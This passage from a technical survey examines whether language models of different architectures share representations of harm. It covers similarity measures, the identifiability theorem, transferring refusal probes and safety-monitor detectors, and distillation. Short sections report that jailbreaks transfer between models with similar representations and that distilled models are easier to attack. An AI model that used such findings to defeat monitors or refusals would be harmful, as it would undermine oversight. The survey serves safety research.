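Three of the five neighbours match, so the overlap is 0.6. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.25 here. With k = 2, the same two models score 0.9, but the average for unrelated models also rises to 0.5. With k = 4, all the other requests are neighbours, so any two models score 1. An overlap therefore means little unless we know both k and n.

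CKA takes all the distances into account. For each model, subtract the average representation from every input's representation, then fill a table K with the inner product of every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

CKA equals 1 if the two sets of representations differ only by a rotation and a uniform change of scale. When each representation is a single number, as in the example, CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns of positions, here 0.90. The score is high because the models agree about the broad layout, with bombs at one end and bread at the other, and it hides their disagreement about picking locks. That disagreement could affect refusal because the request is borderline.

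Huh and colleagues preferred neighbour overlap because CKA gives weight to comparisons that may not matter, such as exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. They had also found only a weak trend with CKA. Using overlap, they compared 78 vision models and found that the models that could solve more tasks were more alike. On 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, with k = 10, they found that better language models overlapped more with vision models. The highest score was 0.16, about sixteen times chance but far below the maximum of 1. They left open whether this gap was noise or a real difference.

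### The dispute over how far models converge

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that part of the apparent convergence came from model size inflating the similarity scores. Even unrelated representations have a CKA above zero, and it rises as the representations get wider relative to the number of inputs. Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

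To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model so that its representations no longer corresponded to the other's. They repeated the whole comparison on the shuffled data many times, including the search for the best layers, and found a threshold τ that chance would rarely exceed. The corrected score is

s_corrected = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

With a threshold of 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.14. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them. This claim, which they called the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, is weaker than the Platonic version, because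 models that agree on all distances must agree on neighbours, but not vice versa.

The weaker Aristotelian hypothesis might be enough to explain why the same recipe works in different models. If harmful requests are neighbours in every model, a modest number of training examples could teach each model to refuse the rest. But the hypothesis would not explain why Bosco and Srinivasan could transfer a detector by rotation. Two models can have all the same neighbours while spacing or arranging the groups differently, and a rotation can't correct for that. So their result, if it holds up, indicates that models represent harm more similarly than the hypothesis requires.

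In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the evidence from neighbours. With only 1,024 inputs, a picture's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it, and two models may pick the same neighbour because the pool contains no closer match. When they expanded the pool to 15 million inputs and kept the number of neighbours (k) at 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For example, a vision model might match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to a caption about the same make of car. When k grew in proportion to the pool, the overlap stayed stable. They concluded that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently.

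We should be careful about applying this result to refusal. The collapse occurred between images and text, while pairs of models that worked with the same kind of data, as two language models do, stayed stable as the pool grew. The result is therefore a serious problem for the idea that all intelligent systems converge, but a much smaller one for the idea that language models do. If two language models did share only broad categories, we would expect a transferred detector to do well on blatant requests and worse on borderline ones.

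Koepke and colleagues also found that newer, more capable language models had stopped becoming more like vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced this partly to poor captions. On a dataset with detailed captions written by people, a language model's overlap with a vision model correlated at 0.66 with its score on a general knowledge test. On two datasets with short or noisy captions, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.26. Overlap did not track performance on a mathematics test. With good captions, vision and language models reached an overlap just above 0.3, while models of the same kind reached about 0.5.

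In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argued that these studies disagree largely because they apply tests of different strength. They put the possible tests in order, so that any two models that exactly pass one test also pass the weaker ones below it. A simplified version, from strongest to weakest, is:

- The models agree on every distance.
- They agree on every distance up to a change of scale, which is what determines CKA.
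- They agree on the order of all distances, from shortest to longest.
- They agree, for each input, on how the others rank by closeness.
- They agree on each input's k nearest neighbours.

Huh and colleagues' hypothesis belongs at the top of this list, but their main evidence comes from the bottom. This difference can matter a great deal, because if one model stretches long distances more than short ones, each input keeps the same neighbours but the two models' CKA may be low.

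Shi and colleagues then questioned the correction that had weakened the evidence from CKA. After random shuffling, CKA averages √(d_A d_B)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and d_A and d_B are the models' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions in which their representations vary. With effective dimensions of 100 and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.10. Some layers have a much higher effective dimension than others, so when researchers correct the best match over all layers, the layers with the highest chance scores can set the threshold even if the best match came from elsewhere. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this changed the score's correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, though the representations had not changed. When Shi and colleagues instead corrected the score at a fixed layer, either halfway through the model or at the end, the trend kept its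 direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

They also argued that the collapse on the larger pool is at least partly due to scale. Adding inputs while keeping k at 10 brings the tenth neighbour closer, so the test depends on finer distinctions. Models can therefore score low on the harder test and high on the easier one. The collapse still counts against the strongest form of the hypothesis, because models with identical representations would pass at any scale.

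There is a possible explanation of why models should agree on neighbours more than on distances. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest that models share knowledge of which attributes each thing has. They write a model's representation of an input X as

f(X) = A (Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + noise

Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros recording which attributes X has, and it is the same for every model. M(X) gives each attribute a weight, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and A assigns each attribute a direction in the model's internal space. The weights, directions and noise can vary with architecture and training. Requests for a bomb and a poison might share the attributes "instructions", "illegal" and "can kill". They would then be close together in any good model, but how close would depend on the weights.

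To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues extracted simple features from models' activations, and these features often matched better across models than the full activations. Language models' representations also matched those of text-embedding models better for common words than for rare ones, as we would expect if rare words came with more noise. If the same were true of harm, representations would match better across models for familiar dangers, such as bombs, than for obscure ones. That could matter for safety, because some of the most serious risks involve specialised knowledge that is rare in ordinary text.

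### Does architecture affect the agreement?

Most of these studies compared transformers only with each other. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, compared four transformers from different developers with Mamba, a state-space model. All five models had between 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, and none had instruction training. The researchers gave each model short texts of several kinds, including facts, questions and logical reasoning, and checked how often a text had the same nearest neighbour in two models' representations. They then repeated the test on a new set of texts.

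| Final-layer comparison | Transformer pairs | Pairs with Mamba | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 0.388 | 0.230 | 0.0063 |
| New texts | 0.474 | 0.306 | 0.0063 |

Architecture seems to have a limited effect. All four Mamba pairs scored below all six transformer pairs on both sets of texts, yet even the weakest Mamba pair scored at least 35 times chance. The gap also varied with depth. It was close to zero three-quarters of the way through the models (0.014 on the original texts and 0.004 on the new ones) and widest at the final layer, where three of the transformers reorganised their representations in a similar way and Mamba did not.

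Gabriel and colleagues got a different ranking when they fitted a linear map from one model's representations to another's and tested whether it could find the matching text among 32 candidates. Mamba pairs were no longer the weakest, and the most accurate map, at 97%, linked Mamba to a transformer. The two designs may therefore share much of the information but arrange it differently, which would fit the finding that a harm detector has to be rotated before it works in a state-space model.

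The study included only one state-space model, so we can't tell whether the gap comes from the architecture or from something else about that model. The method may also have put Mamba at a disadvantage. The researchers averaged each model's activations over all the tokens in a text, but Mamba's last token separated the kinds of text better than its average did. None of the categories consisted of harmful requests, so the study supports the general premise but provides little evidence about harm itself.

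Another comparison found a larger effect of architecture. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared three attention-based models that read text from left to right with FLAN-T5, which also uses attention but has an encoder that reads in both directions. CKA was between 0.16 and 0.42 among the three left-to-right models, which came from different companies, and between 0.013 and 0.11 when one of them was paired with FLAN-T5. By this measure, the type of architecture predicted similarity better than the origin of the training data did. But neighbour overlap didn't separate the two groups, ranging from 0.19 to 0.43 among the left-to-right models and from 0.10 to 0.40 in the pairs with FLAN-T5. FLAN-T5 also had a different training objective, so its low CKA scores can't be attributed to architecture alone.

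The same study shows how misleading CKA can be. In one pair of models, the CKA between middle layers fell from 0.81–0.82 before training to 0.013–0.015 afterwards. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large activations that dominate the measure in trained models. Neighbour overlap rose, as expected, from 0.05–0.06 in the untrained models to 0.18–0.30 in the trained ones.

Shared architecture can also affect neighbour overlap. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 transformers on 800 reasoning problems. Average CKA fell from 0.864 before training to 0.612 after it, and neighbour overlap fell from 0.592 to 0.435. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from the common architecture and that training makes models less similar.

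The baseline is important because a CKA of 0.6 would seem like strong evidence of shared learning if we didn't know that random networks score higher. But the scores don't fully support the conclusion. Untrained networks may look alike because random weights preserve some of the similarity in the wording of the prompts. Training could replace this with similarity based on meaning, and the total score could fall even as the models came to share more knowledge. We can't distinguish these two kinds of similarity from a single score. To find out whether models represent harm similarly, tests on harmful and harmless requests with similar wording are more informative than any general measure of similarity.

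### A shared concept of harm does not guarantee refusal

Usama and Chang also compared stages of processing by dividing each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. This suggests that models take in a problem in similar ways but work towards an answer differently. If refusal followed the same pattern, models would recognise harmful requests in similar ways but differ in how they turn that recognition into a refusal. However, Gabriel and colleagues found more agreement at the final layer than in the middle. The two studies used different models, prompts and measures, so it's hard to say which pattern is more typical.

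Models can also converge on representations that are inaccurate. In three of the four subjects that Usama and Chang tested, models were more alike on the problems that most of them got wrong than on those that most got right, although in one of the three the difference was negligible. Mathematics showed the opposite pattern. Models might similarly converge on a flawed concept of harm, such as one that no longer applies when a request is set in fiction. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that, across 20 models, those with similar representations more often shared weaknesses, and that increasing the similarity made them share more. If convergence helps to explain why safety training works in so many models, it may also help to explain why the same attacks work on so many.

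Information can also be present in two models without having much influence on what they do. Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether its answer would be correct. On other models the probe was right 66% of the time, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the relevant directions from the activations, only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed. Cárdenas Piepereit found a similar result when trying to move activations from one model into another. In all three pairs of left-to-right models, a learned map picked out the right representation from 20 candidates 45% to 50% of the time, but inserting the mapped activations into the receiving model detectably changed its output in only one pair.

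The harm signal does affect refusal in Falcon-Mamba, but Codestral-Mamba rarely refused even though the signal was present.

There is a philosophical reason to expect such cases. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity between two models' internal states is not enough to determine what those states represent, because that also depends on how the rest of each system uses them. A direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones might trigger a refusal in one model and help another write a convincing villain. Pretraining rewards both uses, since human text contains both refusals and villains. Even if every architecture learned the same concept of harm, we would still need to explain why post-training connects it to refusal in each one.

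## What a model's outputs fix about its internal representations

Models might also have similar internal representations because they have similar outputs. If two language models give every possible next token the same probability after every text, then under a fairly mild condition their final representations can differ only by a linear change of coordinates, whatever their architectures. The identifiability explanation is based on this theorem and, unlike the Platonic hypothesis, doesn't need to assume a shared world. But real models never have exactly the same outputs, and when their outputs are only nearly the same, their representations can be far from linearly related.

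### The theorem

The theorem covers models of the form

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summed over all tokens y′

The input x is the text so far, and y is a candidate for the next token. The function f turns the text into a vector of M numbers, the final representation, and g gives each token a vector of the same length. The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the token's logit, or raw score. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, show that transformers like GPT have this form. Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and the hybrids also have it, because their last step is a dot product between one vector for the text and one vector for each token.

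Different vectors can produce the same outputs. Suppose that two models have only two dimensions and three tokens:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final representation of the text | (2, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Vector for "The" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Vector for "Sorry" | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Vector for "Sure" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both models compute logits of 0, 2 and 3, so both give "The" a probability of 3.5%, "Sorry" 26.0% and "Sure" 70.5%. Compared with Model 1, Model 2 halves one coordinate of the text's vector and doubles the same coordinate of the token vectors, and the two changes cancel out.

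According to the theorem, changes of this linear kind are the only ones possible, provided that one of the models meets the diversity condition. This requires the text vectors to span all M dimensions, and the differences between token vectors to span them too. Large vocabularies make the condition easy to meet. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and a representation with only a thousand or so dimensions. If the condition holds and the outputs are equal, there is an invertible matrix A such that, for every text x,

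f(x) = A f′(x)

where f belongs to Model 1 and f′ to Model 2. The proof is short:

1. Choose a reference token y₀ and compare every other token with it. The normalising sum cancels, which leaves log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
2. The two models have the same probabilities, so the left-hand side is the same for both. Therefore f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).
3. Pick M tokens whose differences from y₀ are linearly independent in Model 1. Make these differences the columns of a matrix L, and make the corresponding differences in Model 2 the columns of L′. The M equations then become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
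4. The columns of L are independent, so L has an inverse. Multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.
5. A must be invertible, because otherwise the vectors A f′(x) could not span all M dimensions, as the diversity condition requires of f(x).

In the example, with "The" as the reference token, L is the identity matrix and L′ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal. So A = diag(2, 1), which turns (1, 3) into (2, 3).

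The proof uses only the values of f, not how the network computes them, so f can contain attention, a state-space update or any other mechanism. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues point out in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) that the two networks can have any number of hidden layers and need not share an architecture. This makes identifiability an attractive explanation, since it would make similarity between a transformer and a Mamba model no more surprising than similarity between two transformers.

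Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved an early version of the theorem. They noted that trained models would satisfy it only with unlimited data and computing power. In their experiments, representations got closer to being linearly related as models and datasets grew.

### What happens to probes and directions

If the theorem held exactly, a harm detector could always move from one model to the other, but a probe and a refusal direction would need different conversions. Suppose that a probe in Model 1 has weights w. Its score for a text is

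w·f(x) = w·(A f′(x)) = (Aᵀw)·f′(x)

so the same detector in Model 2 has weights Aᵀw. Every text keeps its old score, and the threshold and AUROC carry over unchanged.

A difference of means, such as the refusal direction r, transforms the other way. Every f(x) is A times f′(x), so r is A times the corresponding difference in Model 2, which is therefore A⁻¹r.

With A = diag(2, 1), suppose that the probe and the difference of means are the same vector in Model 1:

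| | In Model 1 | Rule | In Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | (1, 1) | Aᵀw | (2, 1) |
| Difference of means | (1, 1) | A⁻¹r | (0.5, 1) |

The probe vector and the difference-of-means vector are identical in Model 1 but have a cosine of 0.8 in Model 2, because Model 2 represents one coordinate at half the size. The probe has to weight that coordinate more heavily to compensate, whereas the difference of means shrinks along it. A linear map A always changes the two kinds of vector in the same way only if Aᵀ = A⁻¹, meaning that A is a rotation or a reflection.

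Adding a refusal direction r to Model 1's activations has exactly the same effect on the outputs as adding A⁻¹r to Model 2's. Removing a direction is harder to translate between the models, because the usual method uses r both to measure how much of r an activation contains and as the direction to subtract. An exact equivalent in Model 2 would measure with Aᵀr and subtract along A⁻¹r. A researcher who removed A⁻¹r in the usual way would be making a different intervention, and might wrongly conclude that the two models use the direction differently.

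The theorem also doesn't determine the angles between directions within a model. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular in Model 1, but they become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) in Model 2, with a cosine of −0.6. A finding such as a cosine of 0.7 between the directions for two kinds of refusal may therefore depend on the model's coordinates, and the cosine could differ in another model with identical outputs.

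So the theorem guarantees less than Bosco and Srinivasan found when they transferred a harm probe between architectures by rotation. They first rescaled each dimension, which would undo a matrix like diag(2, 1) but not most invertible matrices, which stretch the space along directions that don't line up with the axes. If their match is as good as it looks, something besides equal outputs must be keeping the models' geometry similar.

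### Models of different sizes

The basic theorem requires both models to have the same number of dimensions, but many pairs of real models have different numbers. Marconato and colleagues removed this requirement and the diversity condition. Their version concerns only the part of the representation that affects the outputs.

Suppose that a model's three token vectors are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their first coordinate is always 1, so the first coordinate of f(x) adds the same amount to every logit, and only the second affects the probabilities. Another model could change the first coordinate of f(x) in any way, even non-linearly, or leave it out, without changing the outputs. Marconato and colleagues proved that two models have the same outputs exactly when the parts of their representations that affect the probabilities are related by an invertible linear map. These parts must have the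 same number of dimensions, which they call the model's effective complexity.

A safety monitor's probe is therefore sure to have a counterpart in another model only if it reads the part of the representation that affects the outputs. A probe that detects harm from the part that doesn't affect them could work perfectly in one model and fail in another because that information is absent.

Marconato and colleagues also studied which linear properties models with the same outputs must share. For example, suppose we append "Is the text written in English?" to a passage and record how a model divides its probability between "yes" and "no". In some models, a linear probe on the passage alone, without the question, can predict this division. They proved that, under suitable conditions, such a probe works for either all models with the same outputs or none. The same would apply to a question about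 whether a request is dangerous.

This result explains why a linear property would be common to many models, but not why any model has it. Marconato and colleagues also noticed that real models are more alike than their theorem requires. In plots of representations along the few directions in which they vary most, related pairs of words often form parallel lines. Models with equal outputs need not show this pattern, because large distortions in the irrelevant part could hide it. The diversity condition may hold in these models, or the training algorithm or architecture may tend to produce tidier representations.

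The two models must also have the same vocabulary. Llama-3.1, Falcon-Mamba and RWKV-6 each use a different set of tokens, so the theorem does not apply to any pair of them. Marconato and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for the tokens that two models share, but they have not proved it.

### When outputs are only nearly equal

No two separately trained models have identical outputs, so the theorem is useful only if nearly equal outputs imply nearly equivalent representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that they may not, at least by the usual measure of closeness. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

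KL = Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / p′(y|x)], summed over tokens y and averaged over texts x

The KL divergence between two models is zero when their outputs are equal. Ordinary next-token training also reduces this quantity, with the true distribution of text as p and the model as p′. Nielsen and colleagues showed that two models can have a KL divergence as small as we like while their representations remain far from linearly related.

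Their construction rearranges the tokens. A simple version has four tokens that might open a reply, with vectors pointing in four directions:

| Direction | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| North | "Sorry" | "Sorry" |
| East | "Unfortunately" | "Sure" |
| South | "Sure" | "Unfortunately" |
| West | "Here" | "Here" |

Each request has a vector of length 1 that points at its most likely opening, and all the token vectors have the same length ρ. The favoured token has a logit of ρ, its two neighbours have 0, and the opposite token has −ρ. When ρ is 6, both models give the favoured token a probability of 99.5%. They differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.5%, so the KL divergence is just 0.015. It is 0.13 when ρ is 3 and 0.00007 when ρ is 12. The request vectors stay the same as ρ changes.

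No linear map turns Model 1's arrangement into Model 2's. "Sorry" requests and "Sure" requests point in opposite directions in Model 1 but are at right angles in Model 2, and a linear map always keeps opposite vectors opposite.

Although the two models behave almost identically, a linear probe can perfectly separate refused requests from answered ones in Model 1, but no linear probe can do so in Model 2. In Model 1, adding the northward and eastward coordinates gives +1 for every refused request and −1 for every answered one. In Model 2, the refused requests point north and south, and the answered ones point east and west. Both groups therefore average to zero, so any weighted sum of the coordinates gives them the same average score.

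Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of models of this kind with token vectors of increasing length ρ. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

The construction depends on near-certain predictions, but language is often less predictable. When a request calls for "Sorry", "Unfortunately" is also a plausible reply, but "Sure" is not. Model 2 ranks "Sure" above "Unfortunately", and training on enough varied replies would penalise it for this. The construction is therefore of most concern where one continuation is almost certain, which may happen if safety training teaches a model to open nearly every refusal with the same few words.

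### Measures of closeness that do work

KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens, but those tokens help determine the geometry. Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined another distance between output distributions, based on log-probabilities. It compares each token's log-probability with that of a reference token, divides by how much this quantity normally varies, and measures how much the difference between the two models varies. A rare token can count as much as a common one. They proved that if this distance is at most ε, then a 0-to-1 measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε.

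This shows that the theorem can still hold when outputs differ slightly, but the guarantee is weak for large models. For models as wide as Llama and Falcon-Mamba, ε would have to be below about 0.00012 for the bound to rule anything out. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and dissimilarity in their experiments grew more slowly than the bound allows.

They also looked for dissimilar representations in trained networks, using image classifiers whose final representation had only two dimensions. The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses, which is the same kind of rearrangement as in the proof. The two networks had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their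 representations was only 0.55.

However, the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is not small, so the experiment shows that equally accurate models can have different representations, but not that models with nearly equal outputs can. Ten clusters in two dimensions are also unusually cramped, with room for only a couple of close neighbours each. In thousands of dimensions, trucks could be near automobiles, ships and horses all at once.

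In another experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained up to twenty networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, to classify points in a plane by their angle. Wider networks had closer outputs by the new distance and more similar representations, and they varied less from one run to the next. The theorem does not predict this result, which suggests that larger networks have some tendency to learn similar solutions, although these were tiny networks trained on an artificial task.

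In their 2026 follow-up, Nielsen and colleagues used a simpler measure, the logit distance. For each text, it compares the two models' full lists of logits, after shifting each list to have an average of zero:

d² = average over texts of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

where u and u′ are the lists. They proved that a small logit distance implies nearly linearly related representations. They also proved that if a concept is linearly readable in one model, a small logit distance limits how badly the best linear probe can do in the other. This is close to the guarantee that someone transferring a harm detector would want.

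A small KL divergence does imply a small logit distance if no token's probability ever falls below some minimum τ, but the guarantee is again weak:

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL

With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues showed that no proof could improve this dependence on τ by much.

The researchers tested the difference on synthetic images of birds. A teacher network learned to identify the class of bird and an attribute such as the colour of its crest. Student networks then learned to imitate only the teacher's class outputs, matching either its probabilities (through KL divergence) or its logits. Finally, the researchers trained linear probes to read the attribute from each network's representation.

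| Network | Accuracy on class | Accuracy of attribute probe | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student matching probabilities | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student matching logits (absolute error) | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student matching logits (squared error) | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would give an accuracy of 0.03. The student that matched probabilities was slightly better than its teacher at the task but had lost almost everything else a linear probe could detect. All these networks had the same architecture, so sharing an architecture did not preserve the concept either.

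The comparison is partly confounded because the students that matched logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so some of their advantage may come from imitating the teacher better in general. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet run the experiment on language models, and they note that models trained in the ordinary way are sometimes more alike than their bounds would suggest. They suggest that the early stages of training may partly explain this.

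### How well this explains safety

Identifiability could help to explain why different architectures have similar representations, but there are several obstacles to applying it to refusal.

The outputs of real models differ most where safety is concerned. For any text, the proof gives a more general equation:

f(x) = A f′(x) + (Lᵀ)⁻¹ δ(x)

where δ(x) lists the differences between the two models' log-probability ratios for the chosen tokens. If the models agree on a text, δ(x) is zero and the linear relationship holds there. If one model starts its reply with "Sorry" and the other with "Sure", δ(x) is large. Two models could therefore match closely on recipes and history essays but not on requests for weapons, and the theorem would be no help with the weapons.

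Average measures of closeness can hide large disagreements on rare texts. Suppose one text in 100,000 is a harmful request and two models have a KL divergence of 1 on every such request, which is a large disagreement. This adds only 0.00001 to the average. The logit distance is also an average over texts, so it has the same weakness. To use these results for safety, researchers would need to measure how much outputs differ on harmful requests alone.

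The theorem also works in only one direction, from similar outputs to similar representations. Bosco and Srinivasan could read harmfulness from the representations of even those models that had no safety training or rarely refused. If these models represent harm in the same way as a chat model that refuses reliably, the reason cannot be that they respond similarly to harmful requests, but it might be that they make similar predictions of ordinary text, since they all learned to predict text in pretraining.

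The most serious obstacle is that the theorem covers only the final representation, while researchers usually find and manipulate refusal in earlier layers. The final representation depends on the sum of what all the layers write to the residual stream, and different contributions can give the same sum. For example, (1, 1) + (1, 2) and (5, 0) + (−3, 3) both equal (2, 3). Equal outputs therefore restrict the sum but not the individual layers' contributions, yet Bosco and Srinivasan got their most useful refusal directions from individual layers.

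Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem. A proof would have to restrict what the later layers can do, because unrestricted layers could undo any rearrangement of the representations before them. These restrictions would probably depend on the design of the later layers, so a theorem about the layers where refusal is usually found might have to include assumptions about architecture.

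## Shared training data and models trained on other models' outputs

The identifiability theorem assumes that two models have similar outputs but does not explain why. One simple explanation is that the models learned from much the same material. A transformer and a Mamba model may both refuse to explain how to build a bomb because they were trained on the same web pages about bombs, the same example refusals, or the answers of an earlier assistant that refused. On this view, safety behaviour looks independent of architecture largely because developers have trained different architectures on similar data.

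### How models come to share material

Pretraining datasets overlap because developers collect much of their text from the same public web. That text includes crime reports, safety warnings, laws and arguments about what people should not be told, so every model could learn a similar distinction between harmful and harmless requests. This would fit the finding that researchers could detect harm in base Mamba models that had no safety training. But the overlap is hard to measure because many developers don't publish their pretraining data.

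Developers can share post-training data more directly. Anyone can download a public set of example conversations, or of preference pairs (two answers to a prompt, one marked as better), and use it on any architecture. For example, Olmo Hybrid went through the same post-training recipe as Olmo 3, a transformer. If the two models refuse similar requests, their shared post-training is an obvious explanation. We would have to train them on different refusals to find out whether they would still refuse similar requests.

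A preference dataset can also pass on a trait that is invisible in it. In a method called logit-linear selection, researchers use a teacher model to score each pair in an existing dataset:

w = [log p(y⁺|x, s) − log p(y⁻|x, s)] − [log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)]

where x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, and s is an instruction to have some trait. The score is high when the instruction makes the teacher favour the preferred answer more strongly. For example, if the teacher finds that answer twice as likely as the other without the instruction and six times as likely with it, w is log 6 − log 2, or about 1.1. Researchers keep the pairs with the highest scores, adjusted for length, and train a student on them. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the student acquires more of the trait, and the effect carries over to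 students that differ from the teacher. A developer who used one model to filter a public preference dataset could therefore slightly bias every model that later trained on it.

Models also learn from text that earlier assistants wrote. Developers collect some of it on purpose, and some enters the training data by accident because chatbots write a growing share of the web.

### Distillation between laboratories

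Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report, draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. It gives several examples:

- In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
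- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese.
- In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans for teams of AI agents to train a smaller model to organise such teams.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that in April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign actors, including China, of running coordinated campaigns through tens of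 thousands of proxy accounts. A commentary from Fudan University interpreted the American response as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

Western laboratories also use Chinese models as teachers and as sources of synthetic data, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's essay. The essay cites an estimate that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% by February 2026. Models adapted from Qwen share its weights as well as its training data, so similar refusals among them would be unsurprising.

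This dispute is about capability, which takes a great deal of data to build. Refusal may take much less, since even very small safety datasets can be effective. A student model could plausibly learn its teacher's refusal behaviour from a modest amount of the teacher's text, even if distillation did little to close the capability gap.

However, the models in the Reuters examples were taught reasoning, languages and planning. A set of solutions to hard problems may contain no refusals, and training on it might even weaken a model's existing ones. For example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs was much easier to attack than an ordinary Llama of the same size. So distillation can make models similarly safe or similarly unsafe, depending on which outputs the developer collects. The documented cases don't show how many of any model's refusals came from another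 company's assistant.

### The same answers from 105 models

If models share so much material, we might expect them to agree even when a question has no single right answer. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested this with 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", that required a one-word reply. It covered 105 models from more than twenty laboratories, and most models answered each prompt eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "rose" 92% for flowers. When asked simply to pick a word, models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the replies.

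When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of their answers were "mustard". People's answers vary much more. In 20 categories for which psychologists had recorded people's first answers, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, compared with 36% of people's. Orange made up 14% of people's first answers for a fruit but only 0.4% of the models' answers (3 of 828). The comparison is rough, because the people were American students in about 2004 and were listing as many examples as they could.

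Copying the web's word frequencies would not produce this pattern. Of the answers the models gave, their top answer was the most common word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. If the models had chosen among those answers in proportion to each word's frequency in ordinary text, the top answer would have averaged 12% of answers, but it averaged 63%.

To see where in training the agreement arises, Parikh tested open models that have published checkpoints from each stage. The measure was surprisal, in bits, where each additional bit means that a model's answers are half as likely among the answers of the 105 models. The results for OLMo 3.1 32B were:

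| Stage | Surprisal (bits) | Answers matching the panel's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.88 | 23% |
| After training on example conversations | 2.44 | 54% |
| After training on preferences | 2.18 | 58% |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.15 | 57% |

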